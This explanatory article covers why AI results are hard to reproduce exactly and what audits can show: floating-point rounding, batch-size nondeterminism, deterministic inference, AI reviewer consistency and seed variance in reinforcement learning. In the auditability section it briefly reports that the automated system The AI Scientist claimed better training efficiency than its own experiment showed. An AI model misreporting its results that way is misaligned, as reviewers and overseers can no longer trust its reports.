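# Reproducibility and auditability of AI methods: why exact replication is hard and what an audit can show

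## How does reproducing a result differ from auditing it?

A research result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again, and auditable if the work leaves records that let an independent reviewer check how the result came about. Both properties let outsiders judge whether to believe the result. Both are difficult to achieve in artificial intelligence (AI) because models' answers often vary randomly, training can cost too much to repeat, and companies change or withdraw the models behind published results.

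Suppose a team uses two methods, A and B, to train a language model (a program that generates text) to solve mathematics problems. On the same test, the model trained with A gets 60 percent of the questions right and the model trained with B gets 65 percent, so the team reports that B beats A by five percentage points. Someone who doubts this can try to reproduce the result by running both methods again to see whether B still scores higher by a similar amount. Or they can audit it by asking for the team's files and tracing how the team got the two scores.

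### What lies behind a score

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. During training, software feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, and calculates which way each weight should move to reduce that error (the gradient). It then shifts every weight slightly and repeats the process with the next batch. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Inference is the use of a network to produce answers without changing its weights.

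Training involves chance at several points, such as when the program picks starting weights or shuffles the examples. The program draws its random numbers from a generator started by a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment with LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, in which 16 training runs with the same settings but different seeds ended at accuracies from 8.6 to 99.0 percent.

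In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the network has no answers to copy, so it makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever earned a high score. The network that chooses the actions is called the policy, and each sequence of actions it generates and then learns from is called a rollout, so the policy produces its own training data during training. For a language model, the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

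### Two words that changed places

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when an independent group gets it using the original team's artifacts, such as code and data, and "replicated" when the group uses artifacts it developed completely independently. For example, someone who finds the five-point gap by running the team's scripts has reproduced the result, while someone who finds it after writing methods A and B from scratch has replicated it.

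In May 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, on the advice of the US National Information Standards Organization. It did not change the badges on older papers, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means roughly the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

Other communities define these terms differently. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. The Academies' distinction depends on whether the data are new, while ACM's depends on who made the artifacts. A team that writes new code but keeps the old test questions doesn't fit neatly into either of the Academies' categories. Desai and colleagues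 cite a review that found 34 different definitions of these and related terms, and a survey at a computing conference where only 32 percent of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. The claim that a result "reproduces" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what matched and how closely.

### Three levels of agreement

| Level | What must match | In the five-point example |
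|---|---|---|
| Identical bits (exact replication) | Every digit of the output | The same code and seeds give 60 and 65 again, with every single answer unchanged |
| Same score within a stated tolerance | The reported number, give or take a margin | B's lead comes out between, say, four and six points |
| Same conclusion from fresh runs (statistical replication) | The finding | New seeds give new scores, and B still leads by more than chance explains |

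"Replication" has its everyday sense in these labels, not ACM's: an exact replication will normally reuse the authors' code.

The National Academies consider it reasonable to expect bit-for-bit identical results from most computations, except in some high-performance computing, where parallel processors can return slightly different but equally credible numbers from the same input. ACM has never required exact repetition. The first version of its badge rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), states that it is "not required, or even expected"; the results must agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. Reviewers for ACM SIGMOD, a database conference, look for behaviour that matches the conclusions, for example that one algorithm is significantly faster than another, because exact timings depend on the hardware.

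Identical bits are strong evidence only for the narrow claim that this code with these inputs gives this output, so the table should not be read as a ranking from best evidence to worst. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,187 configurations for AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions such as sending email). The benchmark scores methods for spotting agents with more privileges than their task needs. With every software dependency fixed, a script reproduced the whole output byte for byte. One detection method scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score. That figure pooled six data sources on which the method's scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On one source, a trivial rule that looked only at the order of the entries scored a perfect 1.000, a sign that the score there reflected how the dataset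 was built. Reproducing the 0.654 exactly does not resolve either problem. Similarly, a five-point gap that appears only under one lucky seed will reappear every time the code is rerun with that seed.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) separates a system's stability today from its ability to return a past decision. To measure stability, the experimenter gives the system each case K times, takes the share of the K answers that match the most common one, and averages over all cases. The historical measure is the share of cases in which today's most common answer matches the most common answer at the start. A lending system that refuses an applicant ten times out of ten scores 1 for stability on that case, but if it approved the same applicant last year, it scores 0 on the historical measure. High stability doesn't show that a system is useful, since a system that refuses every applicant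 also scores 1.

### What makes a result auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. Auditability is the capacity of a system, including the processes of building and testing it, to undergo such an evaluation. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, people's ability to understand how the system reaches its decisions. If the team in the example published every file it has, its work would be transparent, but it would still be hard to audit if nobody could tell which run produced the 65. The records of the network's training may also be complete even though nobody understands why it answers as it does.

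*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of auditability for research agents, which are AI systems that search the literature, run experiments and draft scientific reports. Such an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the cited sources, and a structured map that links each claim to its evidence. The agent does not meet the definition if they have to rerun the experiments or reconstruct its reasoning by hand from logs.

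This excludes systems whose results can be checked only by rerunning them, even if anyone could do so. Verma and colleagues, following earlier work by Li and Goel, instead count reproducibility among the things that strengthen auditability. The argument for the strict version is that checking can take a lot of effort in practice. An automated system called The AI Scientist reported improved training efficiency, although its own experiment had used 23 percent more computation and taken 18 percent longer. According to Rasheed and colleagues, evaluators spent hours in the code and logs to establish this, an effort comparable to doing the research themselves.

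The definition doesn't specify how much less effort counts as "far less", and as agents produce reports with less effort, the same record becomes less auditable even though it hasn't changed. Still, the definition works sensibly in the five-point example. If the team offers only its code and three weeks of computing, the claim doesn't meet it. If the team also supplies every answer from both models, marked with the run it came from, a reviewer can recount the 60 and the 65 in minutes without training anything.

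Zhao applies the idea to single claims. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies the rule to meet (with its version), the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and how those records determine whether the verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao writes about deployed agents, but the method also applies to comparisons between AI methods. The claim "B beats A by five points" doesn't specify any runs, period or records. An auditable version might read, "Over all runs of both methods that the team started in March, B's average score on version 2 of the test exceeds A's by at least four points, according to the score files and the computing cluster's own job log." If the job log is missing, nobody can tell whether the team left out some bad runs, so the verdict is "undecidable".

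### One claim under both checks

A person who reruns the comparison checks whether the gap appears again with the same seeds, with new ones, or on another machine, while an auditor examines how the team arrived at the gap it reported. The auditor checks which questions were in the test and whether either model had already met them in training. The auditor also checks how many runs the team started, which of them went into the averages, who chose the checkpoints, whether that person had already seen the test scores, and whether method A got as much tuning as method B.

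Reproducing a result also requires working code, software and model access, whereas an audit can examine records of the original run. Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, calls rerunning the code the most basic test of reproducibility. As data editor for the American Economic Association's journals, Vilhuber tried this with a short script from a 2023 paper that asked a chatbot to list social harms of AI. The script stopped because it needed a password entered by hand. After a repair, it failed because the software library had dropped a function it used, and then because Vilhuber's account had no access to the model. When it ran, it returned twenty harms worded differently from the original twenty, though job losses headed both lists and several themes recurred. Whether the conclusion had changed is a matter of judgement. Vilhuber notes that log files may be the only evidence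 available when code takes too long to rerun or uses confidential data.

Reproducing and auditing a result also differ in who controls what they require. A bank can decide by itself to keep the inputs and outputs of its lending system, as *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* points out, but if an outside provider owns the underlying model, the provider's update can end the bank's ability to replay an old decision. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every prompt and response because model providers do not guarantee identical output. Its users can later show what passed between them and the model, even if the model never gives that response again.

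A claim can pass a rerun and fail an audit. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, examined a group of papers on training models to reason. The standard recipe is supervised training on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The papers reported that methods which blend the two stages do better. Limozin and colleagues traced much of that advantage to two faults in shared training software that weakened the supervised baseline:

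- The software splits a large batch into smaller pieces and should add up their gradients. With one memory-saving option switched on, only the first piece's gradients reached the step that updates the weights.
- When averaging the error, the software gave every piece equal weight, however many tokens it contained.

The baseline averaged 48.3 points over three seeds with both faults in place, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 54.0 with both repaired. Anyone could reproduce this 5.7-point gap, but it came entirely from bugs. The blended methods ran on different software that lacked the larger fault, so the comparison favored them. On six mathematics tests, the repaired standard recipe scored 57.0, against 53.2 for the best published rival.

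Rerunning the same code would not have exposed these faults. The National Academies warned in 2019 that rerunning faulty code gives consistent but wrong results, and that open code at least lets others find the mistake. An auditor who read only the papers' own logs would probably have missed the faults too, since they were in software that many groups shared. Limozin and colleagues read that software's source and compared its results with those of an independently written program, which scored 53.8. Their check was part audit and part replication in ACM's sense. It also met a condition that Desai and colleagues set for "reproducibility", which is that someone examines whether the implementation is correct. They call a rerun without that step "external repeatability".

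A result can also pass an audit but fail to reproduce, because the records are accurate but the reported gap is due to chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed. On small mathematics tests, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of these tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even if the standard deviation is 5 points, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2), so a five-point gap could easily be chance. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested published models under uniform conditions, several reported gains from reinforcement learning were within the starting model's chance variation.

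All of this can happen without a false entry. The team in the example could have run each method once, logged everything and copied the scores correctly into its paper. An auditor could object that one run per method is too few, but every number in the paper would match the files. Another pair of runs might still put A ahead.

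## Why does the same model answer the same question differently?

A chat service can answer the same question differently even if nobody has changed the model. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors, which can change an answer even when the user has turned the randomness off. Recording the seed lets someone repeat the random choices, but it doesn't control the rounding errors.

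### Random choices made on purpose

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares both numbers before rescaling them, so 0.36 and 0.16 become 69 and 31 percent. The closer T gets to zero, the closer the leading token's share gets to 100 percent. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest logit every time. This is called greedy decoding.

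At any temperature above zero, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The same seed and the same probabilities produce the same draws. In practice, the output of greedy decoding often varies too, even though it involves no random draws and should depend only on the weights and the prompt.

### A sum that depends on its order

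Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁷, or 1.0078125, so the computer rounds anything in between to whichever is closer.

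*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact total is 1.0043.

- If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point of about 1.0039, so the result rounds up to 1.0078125.
- If the program adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result, 1.0016, rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

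Neither result is correct, and they differ by almost 0.8 percent. In FP32, both orders give the same bits for these numbers. But FP32 only makes such differences smaller and rarer. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order of addition still changes the final digits.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A model's logits are the result of a very long series of such sums, so adding in a different order shifts the probabilities slightly. Usually this has no visible effect, because the most likely token leads by more than the shift. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case where the lead was too small. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore produced "know" the first time and "have" the second.

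The model computes each token from the text so far, so once two runs differ by a word, they are continuing different texts. In a mathematics problem, one run may then use a different method and end with a different answer.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences spread. The researchers ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, one at a time. They then repeated the requests on a busy server and compared the answers token by token. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched over their full 512 tokens. But after the first difference, most pairs disagreed again almost immediately. This comparison somewhat overstates the change in meaning, because one extra word early in an answer shifts the position of every later word.

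Longer answers have more places where a near-tie can flip. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, an answer of 500 tokens would be unchanged about 61 percent of the time, but an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never would. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write out long working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in these models often have nearly equal probabilities. When they ran one reasoning model on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, under different hardware and batch settings, more than 90 percent of its answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

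### Why other people's requests matter

A graphics processor (GPU) that multiplies the same two matrices twice gets the same bits both times, even though it runs thousands of threads at once. People usually attribute the changing order of addition to this parallel computing, because the order would vary if each thread added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished. GPUs can perform such additions, called atomic adds, but language models do not use them when they generate text. Nowrin's lecture slides, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explain that engineers rarely need them, since one processor core can work out a whole sum alone, or several cores can combine their partial sums in a fixed order.

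Nowrin's slides present the work of Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, who published a different explanation on 10 September 2025 in Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, the company's research blog. It works as follows:

1. A server gathers requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch, because a GPU handles many requests at once far more efficiently than one after another.
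2. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
3. The programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. A large batch keeps every core busy with sums of its own. With a small batch, many cores would sit idle, so the kernel may cut one long sum into pieces, give them to different cores and add up the partial results.
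4. Cutting up a sum changes the order of addition, and so changes the rounding.

The number of other requests in the batch affects a user's result because it determines how the kernel arranges the work. The contents of those requests have no effect. The server is deterministic if the whole batch counts as the input, but users see only their own request, so the result looks random to them. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that most services give varying output because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". The post adds that this also happens on ordinary processors and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

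He's team tested the explanation by removing the supposed cause. They first asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had at most about an 8 percent chance of matching. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge. When the team swapped in kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, all 1,000 answers were identical.

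The variation disappeared when the team changed the kernels, which is strong evidence about the cause. It does not show how often other prompts or models would diverge. Factors other than batch size can also change the order of addition. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they have to add up their partial results, and Gond and colleagues point out that one common method does this in an order that depends on a request's position in the batch. Moving a model to another type of GPU can also change the digits.

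### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues studied how these effects change test scores. They ran four models with seven or eight billion weights, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model used greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested every configuration in each of the three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the problem sets.

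| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | AIME'24: FP16 | AIME'24: FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | MATH500: FP16 | MATH500: FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

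A difference of 9.15 points on AIME'24 is fewer than three answers, because the test has only 30 questions, but a researcher could move a score by that much just by switching machines. On MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point, or five questions. The zeros for FP32 on AIME'24 did not fully carry over to MATH500, where three of the four models still varied slightly. Answer length was less stable than the scores. In BF16, the number of tokens the first model used on an AIME'24 question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200, which is a serious problem for researchers who claim to have made a model's reasoning shorter.

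Averaging many sampled runs reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues tested this at a temperature of 0.7 with six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. In BF16, the first model's average score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across those combinations of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64. Ordinary sampling could produce this much spread by itself, although they attribute most of it to limited precision. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a seed-to-seed standard deviation of at least 5 points, so an average of 16 runs would have a standard deviation of at least 5/√16, or 1.25 points, on a single unchanging machine. With 64 runs, FP32 varied more than BF16 (0.7 points compared with 0.4), which limited precision can't explain because FP32 is the more precise format.

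A rounding difference that changes a token probably sends a sampled run down a new path, much as a new seed would. If so, rounding is a concern for someone who reports one greedy run as the model's score, but not much of one for someone who already averages over enough seeds.

### What exact repetition costs

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, but this gives up the efficiency of batching. Running the model in FP32 makes flips rare, though Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. They also built a variant called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of its answers diverged across configurations. FP32 and LayerCast both make differences in the output less likely but do not rule them out.

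Batch-invariant kernels rule out differences caused by batch size, but they give up some of the speed that comes from adapting to it. According to a forum summary of the Thinking Machines post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job that took 26 seconds with standard kernels took 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones. Nowrin reports a speed loss of about 20 percent for matrix multiplication alone. On their own hardware, Gond and colleagues measured a peak speed for He's matrix kernel that was 63 percent below the standard kernel's. They also found that SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second in deterministic mode.

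Deterministic inference can also slow down requests from people who didn't ask for it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. SGLang had to run the whole batch through the slower kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, instead checks the output after generating it. The model first generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way. The software then feeds them back through the model in a single pass that always has the same shape, so the sums always happen in the same order. Checking a block of tokens in one pass is much faster than generating them one by one. If the pass produces the same tokens, the software releases them to the user. If one differs, the software keeps everything before it, replaces it with the checking pass's token, discards the rest and continues from there. It also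 replaces the intermediate results stored during fast generation with those from the checking pass, because leftover rounding differences could otherwise affect later tokens.

When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be repeatable, it recomputed at most 11 percent of its tokens and beat SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. Longer blocks lead to more extra computation because the system discards everything after a mismatch. In one test, blocks of 32 tokens added about 7 percent, while blocks of 256 added 46 percent. Gond and colleagues evaluated the system only on an eight-billion-parameter model, so its overhead on the largest models is still unknown.

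Neither LLM-42 nor batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same output on different types of GPU. A laboratory that wants others to reproduce an answer exactly has to record the hardware and the software version along with the prompt, settings and seed.

### Repeated reviews by hosted models

Only the people who run the servers can apply these remedies. Users of a hosted model such as GPT-6 or Claude can call it repeatedly to see how much its answers vary, but this measures only the combined effect of sampling and rounding. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI reviews of scientific papers, which each include a rating that is easy to compare.

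For *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30 percent. Voss's headline, *56.5% Score Drift*, is misleading because 56.5 percent is the share of papers whose score stayed the same, and "drift" suggests change over time, which the study did not measure.

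Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, which seems too harsh because ten matching scores is a demanding standard. A model that independently gave each paper its usual score 94.5 percent of the time would give ten matching scores for only 57 percent of papers (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). The ten actual scores were within one point of each other for at least 91.5 percent of papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared only two reviews per paper, for about 150 papers, and its steadiest reviewers changed their rating in 5 or 6 percent of cases. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the number of repeats.

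A one-point change still matters if it moves a paper from rejection to acceptance. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had four models review a sample of 24 papers twice. The second round changed the verdict on one paper for each of two Claude Opus versions, three papers for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five for Gemini 3.8 Flash. (Switching to a newer version of a model had a much larger effect, discussed in a later section.) *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each model review ten papers ten times. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

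A model can grade consistently without grading well. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific research, had two models grade 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5 percent of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7 percent. On whether a submission passed the first two criteria together, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts always agreed, but only because it failed every submission. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual items that make up a grade, but its inconsistencies more often fell on items that decided whether a submission passed.

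Averages over many cases are much steadier than single verdicts. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Scores varied between runs for 10 to 14 percent of each model's 9,045 answers. Yet no model's average score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the changes in either direction nearly cancelled out. A result about averages can therefore easily replicate statistically even when exact replication fails on a tenth of the cases. That is good enough for ranking models, but not for deciding on a single paper near the acceptance threshold.

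### Does determinism hide what a model can do?

Exact repetition helps developers find bugs that appear only at certain batch sizes. It also removes one source of mismatch between the software that trains a model and the software that generates its text, which is a problem in reinforcement learning. But Gond and colleagues argue against making determinism the default for every request, because much ordinary use benefits from varied answers.

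For anyone testing a model, the bigger worry is that a deterministic answer hides the spread of the model's behaviour. In the earlier run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. A deterministic system would write "know" every time, and someone who saw 1,000 identical answers might conclude that the model was certain. This is more serious in a safety test. If a model gives a dangerous reply to some prompt in 2 percent of sampled runs, a tester who repeats one greedy run 1,000 times will probably see the same harmless reply every time, while users at a normal temperature will sometimes get the dangerous one. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend many sampled runs with error bars for testers with enough resources, and a single greedy run in FP32 only for those without.

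A system can sample and still be repeatable. SGLang does this by using the seed to compute a random-looking number g_i for each token, then choosing the token with the largest value of z_i / T + g_i. If these numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability p_i from the formula above. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so the answer repeats as long as the logits do. A tester can run 100 seeds to see how much the answers vary, then publish the list of seeds so that anyone can regenerate any of the answers exactly.

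This answers the objection only if testers run many seeds, and they may stop at one because its answer is repeatable. If a dangerous reply has a 2 percent chance of appearing, a test with one seed will miss it 98 percent of the time, and a test with 100 seeds will still miss it 13 percent of the time.

Uncontrolled rounding changes an answer only where two tokens are almost equally likely, so it can't replace running more seeds. The 1,000 answers about Feynman came in 80 versions, but all began with the same 102 tokens.

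## Why do identical reinforcement learning runs end differently?

Small rounding differences can grow during reinforcement learning because the policy learns from data it generates. In a chat service, a word changed by rounding affects only that conversation. But if two reinforcement learning runs differ in one action, they train on different data, so their next policies differ, and so does the data those policies collect. Two runs with the same code and settings can therefore end with one policy that has learned the task and another that has not.

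### How one action changes all later data

Reinforcement learning runs can diverge more than supervised runs on a fixed dataset. Two supervised runs with different seeds train on the same examples in different orders. An early error in one run doesn't change the dataset, so later batches push both runs toward the same correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy that stops trying an action also stops collecting evidence about it, so an early error about that action can persist.

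Suppose one slot machine pays out with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. A learner that doesn't know these numbers tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the higher average payout so far. The first two plays can turn out in four ways:

| Better machine | Worse machine | Probability | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Plays the better machine forever |
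| Fails | Pays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Plays the worse machine forever |
| Pays | Pays | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Starts from a tie and may settle on either |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Settles on whichever machine pays first |

If the better machine fails on the first try and the worse one pays, the better machine's average is 0. The worse machine's average starts at 1 and drifts down toward 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because the machine has already paid once. The learner therefore never goes back to the better machine and never corrects its low estimate of it. If both machines fail, a learner that breaks ties at random ends up on the worse one in 45 percent of cases, which raises the share of stuck learners to at least 29 percent.

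After 1,000 plays, a learner on the better machine has won about 600 times and a learner on the worse one about 500 times. The average over many learners falls between these totals and matches neither group.

If the learner instead gets a fixed log of 1,000 plays of each machine, the two averages will be close to 0.6 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so it almost never picks the wrong machine. The order in which it reads the log doesn't affect its choice.

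Practical algorithms explore, meaning they sometimes take a random action, to reduce the risk of getting stuck on a worse choice. If a learner choosing between two slot machines picks at random on one play in ten, it will try the better machine about 50 times in 1,000 plays, even if it chooses the worse one on all the remaining plays, and will probably learn that the better machine pays more. But a video game or a robot presents far more situations, and training may end before random actions uncover the better behaviour.

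### Games and simulated robots

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016, so chance alone should produce a gap at least that large about once in 600 comparisons. A reader who didn't know both groups used the same algorithm would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

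Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and anyone who picks a division because its groups differ sharply will get a misleadingly small p-value. So the experiment shows that such a gap between groups can occur, but not how often. It was still a fair warning at the time, because some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best of several. Henderson and colleagues also compared three implementations of the same algorithm. With the same network size, the implementations had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

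A seed usually controls several random choices at once, so changing it doesn't show which of them matters. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested these choices separately. They trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout using deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. They first removed every source of randomness from the program and confirmed that repeated runs produced identical weights. They then restored one source at a time and trained five networks with each.

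| Source of variation restored | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Order in which training samples past experience | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| Rounding on the GPU | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |
| Randomness in the game itself | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |

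The GPU row is the most surprising because its five runs had the same starting weights, exploratory actions and game, and differed only in the last digits of their arithmetic. These differences took tens of thousands of steps to change an action. After that, each network learned from different experience, and the scores spread further apart as training continued. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect.

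The ranking is uncertain because each row has only five runs. Sampling order, for example, has the smallest effect on final scores, with a spread of 6.7 percent, but the spread rises to 21.5 percent when each run is scored by its best checkpoint. The five runs in the first row are identical, so they amount to one observation. Their score of 146.7 is higher than the average of every other group, so the seeds were probably slightly lucky. The same deterministic program produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU and different software versions.

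Five or ten runs are too few to show the shape of the variation. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, using different seeds. A statistical test rejected a normal, bell-shaped distribution for about two thirds of the sets of scores. Some were lopsided, and others had two separate peaks, like the scores of the slot-machine learners. On a task where the policy must swing a pendulum upright, 30 percent of PPO runs failed, with scores near zero. The range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, excluded all the failed runs.

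Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measure spread by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the range of possible scores:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score)

An algorithm that always fails has almost no spread, so the main comparison excludes tasks on which at least one algorithm's near-best runs scored below 200 out of 1,000. On the remaining 21 tasks, the average spread was 29 percent for PPO and 20 percent for SAC. It was 12 percent for TD-MPC and 18 percent for TD-MPC2, two newer algorithms that also learn a model of their surroundings. In three supervised image tasks, also with 100 runs each, the largest spread was 5 percent and no run failed.

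This fits the feedback-loop explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the tasks also differ. Recognising objects in photographs may be less sensitive to small differences between runs than balancing a robot. Supervised training can fail too, as the LeNet5 runs show. The algorithm also matters. When Tanaka and Mahmood added two steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, the spread of PPO's results generally narrowed, while SAC's mostly stayed the same or grew.

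### Smaller differences between language models

Recent reinforcement learning on language models has often produced much closer results. For *MLToolBench* (2026), researchers trained an agent with 35 billion weights to carry out machine learning projects, using two methods with three seeds each. On familiar kinds of task, one method's success rates ranged from 68.0 to 69.2 percent and the other's from 46.8 to 48.8 percent, so the first method did better whichever seeds were compared. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports similar stability for models that write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1 point for one with 7 billion.

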